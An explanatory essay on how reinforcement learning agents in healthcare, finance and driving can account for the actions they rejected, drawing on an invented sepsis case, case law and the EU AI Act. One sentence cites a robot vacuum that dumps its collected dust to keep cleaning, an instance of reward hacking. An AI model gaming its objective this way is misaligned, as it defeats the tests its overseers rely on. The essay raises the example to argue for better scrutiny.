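# Transparency requirements for reinforcement learning in healthcare, finance and autonomous systems

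## Reinforcement learning agents and the actions they do not take

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what follows. Training aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. The method became well known through games, and *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, describes how agents outplayed humans at Go, chess and poker. Researchers have since applied it to drug dosing, trading and driving, where people have reason to ask about the actions an agent passed over as well as the one it took.

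### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, apply these terms to the intensive care unit. The state is the patient's condition, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. An action is a treatment, the transition probabilities amount to a prognosis, and the reward rises when the patient improves. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, which Liu and colleagues liken to a clinical protocol that can take more of the individual patient's details into account.

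An agent adds up rewards over time, usually giving less weight to later ones. The total is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor strongly affects how much later rewards count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an advertising bidder at Meta with a factor of 0.9998 per minute, so that a reward a day away keeps about three quarters of its weight. A product-ranking system at the shopping site Taobao uses 0.5 per day, so a reward a week away keeps less than 1 per cent. The engineers of a controller for cooling plants in commercial buildings dropped discounting and counted energy over a fixed period, because they found that facility managers could reason about this more easily.

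The quantity that bears most directly on rejected actions is the action value, or Q-value. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, and π chooses every later action ]

The E stands for an average over random outcomes. The action a need not be the one the policy would pick, so an agent can have a Q-value for every available action, including those it never takes. Many agents then choose the action with the highest value.

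Q-learning, a common training method, builds up these values from experience. After each step the algorithm adjusts its old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning moves its old estimate of an action's value a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. The estimated value of a treatment at noon therefore depends on the estimated value of treatments at one o'clock, and an error in the later estimate carries over into the earlier one.

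Some agents have no Q-values. The YouTube recommender that Rawat describes learned its policy directly and assigned a probability to each video. A low probability means that the agent would rarely choose an action, but it is not an estimate of what would happen if the agent did.

### Why an alternative is a different future

A classifier sorts an input into a category, such as a scan that shows a tumour or a payment that looks like fraud. Bekkemoen notes that the mathematics of training one assumes that the examples are independent of each other and that the response is immediate. A learned controller, meaning a policy obtained by training and used to act on or advise about a real process, changes the situations it will face next. Each treatment moves the patient into a new condition, and the next decision starts from there. Asking why a controller did not choose another dose therefore means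 asking about the hours that would have followed that dose, whereas asking why a classifier did not choose another label concerns only one input.

Engineers can check whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. Horizon, a training platform that Rawat describes, does this by fitting a model of next states and rewards to past data. If nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, the problem is not sequential and an ordinary predictive score is enough. If nothing in the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, engineers need only estimate the return of each action separately. Phone notifications needed reinforcement learning because much of the value of sending one comes long after the decision to send it.

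Rawat also simulates a shop that sets a discount for each arriving customer. Past discounts shape what customers expect, so a larger discount now reduces demand at any given discount later. With some randomness mixed into every policy, the policy of charging full price scored 3.95. The policy that chose the largest immediate margin scored 3.61, about the same as picking discounts at random, even though its choices looked better for each individual customer.

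Q is defined as if the agent's own policy will make every later decision. If a doctor overrides the agent and then manages the patient without it, the Q-value of the doctor's choice no longer describes what will happen to the patient.

### An invented patient

This case and its numbers are invented. A patient has sepsis, in which a disordered response to infection damages the body's organs. Her mean blood pressure is low, at 62 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). An agent that advises the intensive care unit can recommend intravenous fluids alone, or fluids with a low or high dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. It calculates each action's value as the estimated chance of survival minus separate penalties for injury from the drug and for fluid overload.

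| Action | Estimated survival | Drug-injury penalty | Fluid-overload penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids only | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Low vasopressor dose | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| High vasopressor dose | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The agent picks the low dose because the high dose has larger penalties (0.10 against 0.07), although it estimates survival to be two percentage points higher with the high dose. Someone who saw only the last column would learn that the decision was close, but not that the agent had rejected the dose with higher estimated survival. Reward decomposition splits a value into its parts so that people can see such trade-offs.

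Doctors argue about this trade-off. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which earlier vasopressors with less fluid led to similar mortality to a more liberal use of fluid, but required more intensive care. Critics of large fixed volumes of fluid point to swollen tissue and strain on the heart. An agent's designers have to put numbers on such harms, but there is no agreed scale. A 2025 systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, identifies the lack of clear standards for what to reward as the most notable obstacle to clinical use. Liu and colleagues describe three agents that researchers trained on the same intensive care database. One was rewarded if the patient was alive at 90 days, another if the patient survived to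 hospital discharge, and the third was penalized for each extra hour a patient spent on a ventilator.

### Five questions about the alternatives

People who ask about the actions an agent did not take may want quite different things. For the invented patient the possible questions, and their answers, are these:

1. *Options: which actions were open?* The agent could recommend fluids only, a low vasopressor dose or a high one.
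2. *Ranking: how did they compare?* The low dose came first at 0.71, the high dose second at 0.70 and fluids only last at 0.66.
3. *Consequences: what would each have led to?* On the agent's estimates the high dose meant 80 per cent survival with the most drug injury, the low dose 78 per cent with less, and fluids only 74 per cent with the most fluid overload.
4. *What would have changed the choice?* Had the patient's condition made the high dose safer, so that its drug-injury penalty was 0.07 with all else equal, the agent would have chosen it at 0.72.
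5. *Evidence: what supports these answers?* The figures are estimates that the agent learned from records of patients whom clinicians treated, and no trial has tested them.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, an exact ranking of doses can still leave a family with no idea how the dose the agent did not choose would have affected the patient.

An agent can choose only among the actions its designers gave it, so a full account of its options would include the actions they left out. In Liu and colleagues' review, one agent chose between eleven ranges of blood glucose, and another could only keep a patient on a ventilator or take the patient off it. The invented agent has three actions. A doctor treating the same patient might first raise her legs to see whether her heart responds to extra fluid, a test that Nguyen and colleagues list among current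 methods, but the agent has no way to suggest it.

Record-keeping also limits what can be explained about actions an agent did not take. For every decision, Horizon logs the set of available actions and the probability of the one the policy chose. Bekkemoen's notation also lets the available actions vary by state, with a separate set A(s) for each. If a log holds only the state, the action and the result, nobody can say with confidence a year later which other actions were available.

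### A faithful account and a true one

A faithful account of an agent correctly describes what determined its choice, but it need not be a true account of what would have happened under another action. For example, "The agent chose the low dose because it valued that dose at 0.71 and the high dose at 0.70" is faithful if those values determined the choice, even if the patient died and the high dose would have saved them.

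An explanation can also be medically correct but misrepresent how the agent reached its recommendation. A note beside the recommendation might correctly warn that high vasopressor doses can injure patients. But if the agent gave the high dose a low score because of a quirk in one hospital's records, the note gives a false picture of the agent. Bekkemoen cites an image classifier that could choose a label based on a watermark in the picture. A faithful explanation of that classifier has to mention the watermark, even if this makes the system look unreliable.

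Medical records make the gap hard to close because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, they show what clinicians chose to do but not what would have happened under another treatment. Learning from them usually requires assuming that they contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, which is rarely true. For instance, doctors might have reserved high doses for the patients who looked sickest without recording how they looked. The agent would then associate high doses with death and underestimate their value. Rawat adds that an agent learning from a fixed log can assign unrealistic values to actions that never appear in the log for a given state. The estimates are therefore weakest for the treatments that clinicians seldom gave, which may well be the ones somebody asks about.

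Someone with access to the agent can establish how it ranked its options, what would have changed its choice, and what it predicted the high dose would lead to, because these are all facts about the agent. Establishing what the high dose would actually have done to the patient requires evidence from outside the agent.

### Where reinforcement learning is in use

Rawat's survey of production systems finds that reinforcement learning is confined to particular components, surrounded by older software and people. Meta, for example, uses it to tune about two dozen parameters of an existing advertising bidder, but never deploys the neural networks that do the tuning. Whether a sector "uses" reinforcement learning depends a good deal on whether such cases count.

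In health care, the high-stakes uses of reinforcement learning are still at the research stage. Nguyen and colleagues (May 2026) describe the work on fluids and vasopressors, including a sepsis policy known as the AI Clinician, as mostly retrospective, and they call the absence of prospective randomised trials a major barrier to adoption. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* (2025) presents a tool for choosing antibiotic treatment but warns that it should not yet be used directly for decisions about new patients. Automated insulin delivery is well established, but reinforcement learning is new to it. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (September 2026) predicts that in the near term machine learning will make proven control methods more efficient, not replace them.

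Lower-stakes uses have got further. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (2026) reports a four-week preliminary evaluation of a rehabilitation planner that picks the action with the highest Q-value. Google researchers and academic partners ran a large randomised trial of an exercise coach, reported in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026).

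Finance is harder to assess because firms have little reason to publish their trading methods. The best recent account comes from FMSB, an industry standards body for wholesale markets, which based its paper *AI in Trading* (2026) on discussions with its members. *AI in Trading* reports that most AI is used in small modules that forecast prices or measure liquidity for a larger trading system. People supervise those systems, and separate controls cap the size and price of orders before they reach the market. The paper lists reinforcement learning among the "moderate to advanced" techniques but does not report how many firms use it. Rawat discusses a well-known study that used a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq data to train agents to sell blocks of shares, but does not count it as a deployment because the evaluation never involved live trading. LiquidityFinder, a market-information site,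 reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. This report is secondhand, and approval does not show how much trading uses the order type, but it suggests at least one use close to the market.

Among physical systems, the building-cooling controller is the clearest case of an agent choosing actions live. In Rawat's account, it samples many possible settings, discards those whose predicted effects come too close to a comfort or safety limit, and chooses the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. If none remain, it returns control to the conventional system. In trials of about three months each, it cut the cooling plant's energy use by 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at another.

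Autonomous road vehicles are widely used, but how much they rely on reinforcement learning is uncertain. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to Tsui (2026) in *ML at Waymo*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions reinforcement learning as part of training the model behind its driving system, but this does not establish that a policy learned through reinforcement learning drives the car. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which concerns training a single network to go from sensor data to driving decisions, calls such methods "still in an early stage" and blames hand-built rewards and unstable training.

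Waymo (2026) also describes a separate onboard layer, built partly with reinforcement learning, that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a passenger asks why the car did not change lanes, the reason may be that the driving system never proposed that path, or that it did and the checking layer rejected it.

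## Why high-stakes decisions call for an account of the alternatives

If the daughter of the invented sepsis patient asks why her mother received a low dose of vasopressor, she probably has an alternative in mind. She may mean "rather than a high dose" or "rather than fluids alone", and each question needs a different answer.

### The contrast behind a why-question

The philosopher Peter Lipton built an account of explanation around this second half in a 1990 essay, *Contrastive Explanation*. He called what happened the fact and what did not happen the foil. On his account, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires a causal difference: something that helped to bring about P and has no counterpart in the history of Q's failure to happen. This requirement reduces the number of causes worth mentioning. Lipton notes in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but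 normally only the spark explains it. Oxygen does not explain why the fire broke out today rather than yesterday, because it was present on both days.

An answer that explains a choice over one alternative may not explain it over another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose it over tea, which would also have dealt with his thirst. Similarly, "her blood pressure was too low" might explain why the agent preferred a low dose of vasopressor to fluids alone, but not why it preferred a low dose to a high one.

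Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this work to artificial intelligence. His survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people ask only for contrastive explanations and that complete ones would overwhelm them. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and colleagues add a point from Lipton that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because one needs to know only what differs between the two cases. An engineer could explain why the invented agent chose the low dose over the high one by saying that the high dose's extra risk of drug injury outweighed its advantages, without describing the whole neural network.

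People often don't state the foil, and Miller concludes that somebody then has to work out what it is. A screen that always compares the agent's choice with its second-ranked action will answer the wrong question for a nurse who expected fluids alone. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues for a foil that reflects the decision-maker's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in that reasoning. This requires guessing what the person was thinking, and the guess can be wrong. The foil may also be an action that the designers left out of the agent's options, such as the leg-raising test, and then the agent has no value for it to compare.

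Two other kinds of explanation can be mistaken for contrastive ones. The first is a complete explanation of each option, which Miller observes is what most earlier work produced, leaving the reader to find the difference. The second is a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. The 2024 paper warns against confusing it with a contrastive explanation. For example, "The high dose carried too much risk of injury" is contrastive and answers the daughter's question about the high dose, while "With healthier blood vessels she would have received it" is counterfactual and describes what would have had to be different about her mother.

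Lipton and Miller give good reason to think that an explanation, where somebody owes one, should usually compare the choice with a particular alternative. Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question contains an implicit contrast. Even if every one does, a finding about how people explain things to each other does not show that a hospital or a bank owes anyone an explanation, so that obligation needs a separate justification.

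### What doctors owe their patients

British doctors already have a duty to tell patients about reasonable alternatives to a recommended treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a diabetic woman whose obstetrician had not warned her of a risk of about 9 to 10 per cent of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician testified that she did not mention it because most women who knew would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests.

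The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges refused to let medical opinion determine how much doctors must disclose. Patients may have non-medical reasons for accepting or refusing a risk, and how much a doctor chooses to tell them depends more on her attitude to patients than on her medical knowledge.

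This duty covers three of the five questions: the options, their consequences and their ranking. Ranking is included because the court expected the doctor to explain why she considers one treatment medically preferable to the others. The duty does not extend to the facts that would have changed her advice. Handing over an agent's table of values would not satisfy it. The judges wrote that the significance of a risk cannot be reduced to percentages, and that doctors do not fulfil the duty by bombarding patients with technical information they cannot be expected to grasp. They answered the objection that consultations are too short for such conversations by saying that a legal duty requires even hurried doctors to stop and have them.

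A doctor does not have to consult a patient who needs urgent treatment and is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. Many patients with severe sepsis are in that position, so the duty to discuss alternatives may not apply to some of the decisions that reinforcement learning researchers have studied most.

*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The case note *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* quotes a prediction that the breadth of that phrase was likely to end up in court. The UK Supreme Court settled the question in *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, died of a heart condition the day after he left hospital. His family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She had not considered them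 appropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. Some doctors would have prescribed them anyway, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her.

The court unanimously found that she had not been negligent. It gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor judges four to be reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement, she need not mention the other six. But she must discuss all four, not only the one she prefers. The family's lawyer objected that a patient might then never hear of a treatment that another responsible doctor would have offered. The judges replied that the patient's right to choose begins once the doctor has identified the reasonable treatments (*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, 2024, full judgment published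 by the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting). Otherwise doctors would have to present treatments they considered unsuitable, and patients would struggle to make sense of so much information.

Neither case involved software, but both affect how a doctor could use it. The actions an agent can recommend are not the same as the reasonable alternatives in *McCulloch*, because the agent's designers may have chosen those actions to suit the data. A doctor who discussed only those actions might leave out a treatment she considers reasonable, and so breach her duty. A doctor who knows the treatments well can still do most of what *Montgomery* requires without an explanation from the agent. She most needs an explanation when she follows a recommendation she would not have reached herself, because she still has to tell the patient why it is preferable.

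### What brokers must consider

American brokers have a weaker duty. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation Best Interest, which governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers. The rule's text, which eCFR publishes as *Regulation best interest*, requires a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, but it does not mention alternatives. The SEC wrote in its accompanying explanation, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), that brokers generally should consider reasonably available alternatives, and called this inherent in a best-interest recommendation.

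Brokers do not have to examine every product or find the best one. Morgan Stanley told the SEC that it offered retail customers about 300 large-company stock funds, among other products. The rule also does not require brokers to document why they thought a recommendation was in the customer's interest. Brokers must therefore consider alternatives but, unlike doctors, do not have to discuss them with the customer. In explaining the rule, the SEC mentions a stricter one that requires advisers to municipal bodies to tell their clients whether they considered other feasible options.

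The SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, which has no legal force, adds that staff expect brokers to compare alternatives early on, rather than after they have decided. Comparing different share classes of one fund is unlikely to be enough. If the comparison shows that nothing on a firm's menu suits the customer, the broker should not recommend any of it.

These expectations would be hard for some learned controllers to meet. If a program picks a fund and then generates a comparison with three others for its records, the comparison played no part in the choice. An agent that estimates a value for every fund does compare them before choosing. But unless its designers included "recommend nothing" among its actions, it will always recommend a fund, even when every fund is unsuitable.

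### Contesting and overriding a decision

A person who contests a decision usually wants a different one. The Court of Justice of the European Union has linked the explanation of automated credit scores to the right to challenge them. A refused applicant who knows what would have led to approval has something specific to argue. But applicants can also contest a decision without knowing the alternatives, for example by objecting that the lender used somebody else's income or had no right to use the data.

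The argument is stronger for overseers, because a person who rejects a controller's action has to choose an alternative, even if that is waiting or handing over control. In intensive care or on a motorway, doing nothing also has consequences. The professional guidance that the court quoted in *Montgomery* accordingly lists "no treatment" among the options that a doctor should explain.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examine what overseeing the AI Clinician would involve. The system reads 48 features of a patient's record and recommends broad dose ranges for fluid and vasopressor for each four-hour period. Although a doctor makes the final decision and so seems to remain responsible, they see a dilemma. If doctors take the time to form their own view, the system adds little, but if they accept its advice blindly, they lack the control and understanding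 that philosophers usually require before holding someone morally responsible.

An account of the alternatives could ease this dilemma, because checking a specific claim, such as that less fluid would reduce the chance of survival, is quicker than working out the whole treatment again. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. Habli and colleagues point out that patients lose some fluid that electronic records do not capture, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. A doctor at the bedside can override that recommendation without needing the system to explain it. When nothing looks wrong, the agent's ranking of the alternatives may help her notice a problem, or it may make her more inclined to defer, since clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

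A doctor who overrides the agent and then takes over can no longer rely on its Q-values, because they estimate the outcome if the agent makes every later decision.

### Looking back after an accident

After someone is harmed, investigators want to know whether a safer action was available, and they cannot find out by studying only what happened. In *McCulloch*, the family alleged that the cardiologist should have mentioned the drug, that Mr McCulloch would then have taken it, and that he would have lived. The last two allegations concern events that never took place. In *Montgomery*, the trial judge found that the mother would have refused a caesarean even if she had known the risk. The Supreme Court pointed to evidence to the contrary, including the obstetrician's testimony that the mother would have asked for one.

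Investigators of a learned controller can use a good log to see whether the safer action was open to the controller and how it ranked. Accident recorders may also preserve what the vehicle was doing. Neither source shows whether the safer action would have prevented the harm, so investigators also need a simulation or a physical reconstruction. They also need the controller's estimates from the time, to avoid judging its choice by what they learned later. The SEC similarly assesses a broker's recommendation as of the moment the broker made it.

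A system may act badly for reasons that have little to do with how it ranked its options. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The car could physically have braked earlier. An account of how the software scored its options would have left out both its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian and the engineers' decision to delay braking.

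### The case for trials over explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against demanding explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains unclear. London argues that doctors often understand disease too poorly to rely on theory, and that treatments with convincing rationales have proved useless or harmful. He concludes that they should rely on careful evidence that a treatment works. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to put explainability ahead of accuracy, and wants each system to be rigorously tested on a defined task and used only for that task.

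The argument for using an opaque policy when it saves more lives is hard to dismiss. Suppose a well-run trial showed that an opaque sepsis policy saved three more patients in every hundred than one whose reasoning doctors could follow. A hospital that chose the explainable policy would be accepting those extra deaths in exchange for an explanation. Most patients, if asked, would presumably choose the opaque one.

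Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raise a different objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), arguing that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions. A heat map can show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a classifier, but not what the classifier found there or whether it was medically sensible. Doctors tend to fill in a sensible reason themselves. Many explanations are also approximations of the model, with errors of their own, so a doctor who uses one to decide whether to trust a prediction may become falsely confident. Ghassemi and her colleagues would prefer thorough validation, although they accept that explanations can help developers and auditors examine a system's overall behaviour.

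The same worry applies to reinforcement learning, perhaps more strongly. A chart of how a patient would have done on the high dose is easier to believe than a coloured patch on an X-ray. The doctor cannot check the chart against a real outcome, because the patient never received that dose.

### What a trial leaves open

London's examples concern mechanism, and a doctor can know the alternatives to a drug without knowing how it works. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not have to explain how it acts on the brain, but under *Montgomery* she must discuss its risks and the other reasonable treatments. London's argument therefore counts against requiring an account of how a network computes its values, but much less against requiring a list of the options and their likely effects. Logging the available actions does not make the network less accurate.

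London's argument also depends on evidence that is mostly missing. The sepsis policies still lack randomised trials like those that support aspirin, so by his own standard they are not ready for use, with or without explanations.

Even a successful trial would show only that a policy is better on average. If 78 per cent of patients survived under an agent's policy and 75 per cent under usual care, the policy might still have raised survival to 80 per cent for four-fifths of patients and lowered it to 70 per cent for the rest. Regulation Best Interest makes a similar distinction by requiring a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation could suit at least some customers, and a separate one to believe that it suits the particular customer.

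Doctors face this problem with every drug, as London could point out, but a drug trial at least compares the treatments a doctor is choosing between. A trial of a policy tests thousands of different recommendations together against usual care. The policy could do better than usual care even if the agent were wrong to recommend low doses over high ones for patients like the invented one, as long as its other recommendations made up for the error. To find out which dose is better for those patients, researchers would have to randomise similar patients between the two.

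An explanation does not settle the question either, since the agent's estimates are no substitute for such a trial. But it can expose a reason that a doctor knows to be wrong for this patient. It may also reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that throws out the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. The robot would pass a test that measured only cleaning time.

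Ghassemi and her co-authors are harder to answer. Their criticism of approximations does not apply to a list of available actions, or to Q-values read directly from an agent that used them to choose. But an accurate report of a bad estimate can mislead a doctor just as badly. The invented agent's values of 0.71 and 0.70 would look just as precise if only a handful of similar patients had ever received the high dose. Showing that patient count next to the values would give the doctor a reason to doubt them.

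## What European Union law requires across sectors

The duties of British doctors and American brokers fall on whoever gives the advice, while European Union law adds duties for the companies that build and use the software. Two laws apply across sectors. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of information about identifiable people. Neither expressly requires anyone to account for the actions a system did not take, but some of their general duties could require part of such an account, depending on how courts and regulators interpret them.

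### Learned controllers inside and outside the AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A learned policy clearly fits this definition, but the Act's demanding duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, sets out two ways for a system to become high-risk. The system can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, or it can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under EU product law.

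In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The regulation did not change Annex III or Articles 12 (logs), 13 (information for deployers), 14 (human oversight) and 86 (explanations for affected people).

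| Learned controller | Position under the amended Act | Do Articles 12–14 apply? | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk through Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk through product law | From 2 August 2028, with possible exemptions | Generally no |
| Safety component of machinery | Moved to machinery law | Not directly; matching rules due by 2 August 2028 | No |
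| Safety component of a vehicle or aircraft | Mostly left to sector law | Not directly | No |
| Trading algorithm | Apparently not high-risk | No | No |

Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. A provider can normally argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does. A reinforcement learning agent that decides when to phone late payers would be harder to classify, because it might never evaluate anyone's creditworthiness.

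Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not include trading algorithms. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas it already covers. Credit scoring falls under access to essential services, an area that does not easily fit trading on a stock exchange. A bank that trains one agent to score borrowers and another to sell shares would therefore have high-risk duties under the Act only for the credit-scoring agent.

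Medical device makers pressed for an exclusion from the AI Act's direct application but did not get one, and Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes the sector's disappointment. A sepsis agent sold to hospitals would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device and medical device law required an outside body to assess it. However, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit particular AI Act duties for those products, including the logging, information and oversight duties. The final requirements for medical devices therefore remain unsettled.

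The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to the group of products governed by sector law, and told the Commission to add requirements matching those of the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. Vehicles and aircraft were already in that group, and their sector laws are supposed to incorporate equivalents of the AI Act's high-risk requirements "in due course". For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components, which leaves it room to adapt those requirements.

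The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of a safety component. A system that solely optimises performance or improves efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The agent that cut energy use in commercial cooling plants would therefore probably not count, even if product law covered the plants. The same regulation's codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems include one for "AI systems that learn from their environment", which comes close to naming reinforcement learning. This code helps determine which bodies may assess such systems but adds no duty to explain them.

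Much of the medical research on reinforcement learning is outside the Act for now. The Act exempts development work before a product reaches the market and systems that exist solely for scientific research. The development exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tried its sepsis agent on patients before launch could not rely on it.

High-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same exemption covers later copies of the model, as long as the design stays the same. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a policy on new data counts as a design change. For a learned controller, this could matter more than the deadline, since retraining can change which action it picks without any change to the surrounding software.

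### Logs

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These logs must include when somebody used the system, which database it searched and which input produced a match. The Act has no such list for a system that recommends drug doses, so a log of the patient's condition, the recommended dose and the time might be enough. The Horizon platform records every available action and the probability of the chosen one, which is more than Article 12 explicitly requires.

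A regulator could argue that Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of the options an agent was choosing between. The article calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and it is hard to trace how an agent made a choice without knowing its options. This argument seems reasonable, but no court can test it in a case about a dosing agent until the logging duty applies.

Sparse logs would also limit later investigations. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation that companies create or maintain under the Act, but they cannot recover options that nobody recorded. On the five questions about alternatives, Article 12 contributes evidence by preserving a history of what the system did, but whether that history must include the options is open to interpretation.

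### Information for the deployer

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that the Act does not require every high-risk system to have this ability.

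These instructions mostly concern evidence. A hospital would learn from them how well a sepsis agent performed in tests, and perhaps that it performed worse for some groups of patients. The instructions describe the system in general, so they need not include how it ranked the options in a particular patient's case.

The general duty to make output interpretable might extend further. A doctor probably could not interpret "low vasopressor dose" properly without knowing what else the agent could have recommended, and listing the possible actions in the instructions would take little effort. The case for showing how the agent ranked those actions is weaker but still plausible, because a doctor might treat a recommendation differently if she knew that its value was 0.71 and the next option's was 0.70. Nothing in Article 13 suggests a duty to disclose the predicted consequences of each rejected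 dose, or the facts that would have changed the choice.

Regulators receive more information than deployers. The provider must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and assessment bodies, including what the system is designed to optimise for and how much its different parameters matter. For a reinforcement learning agent, this should include the reward. The documentation for the invented sepsis agent would have to include the penalties that led it to reject the high dose, but the Act does not entitle the doctor or the patient to see this documentation.

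Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and providers must identify any gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act. Its examples concern the people a system is used on. But a sepsis agent could learn from patients of every age and background and still have seen very few high doses, so a careful provider would check for gaps in the actions the data cover as well as in the patients.

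### Oversight and the power to override

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements (quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

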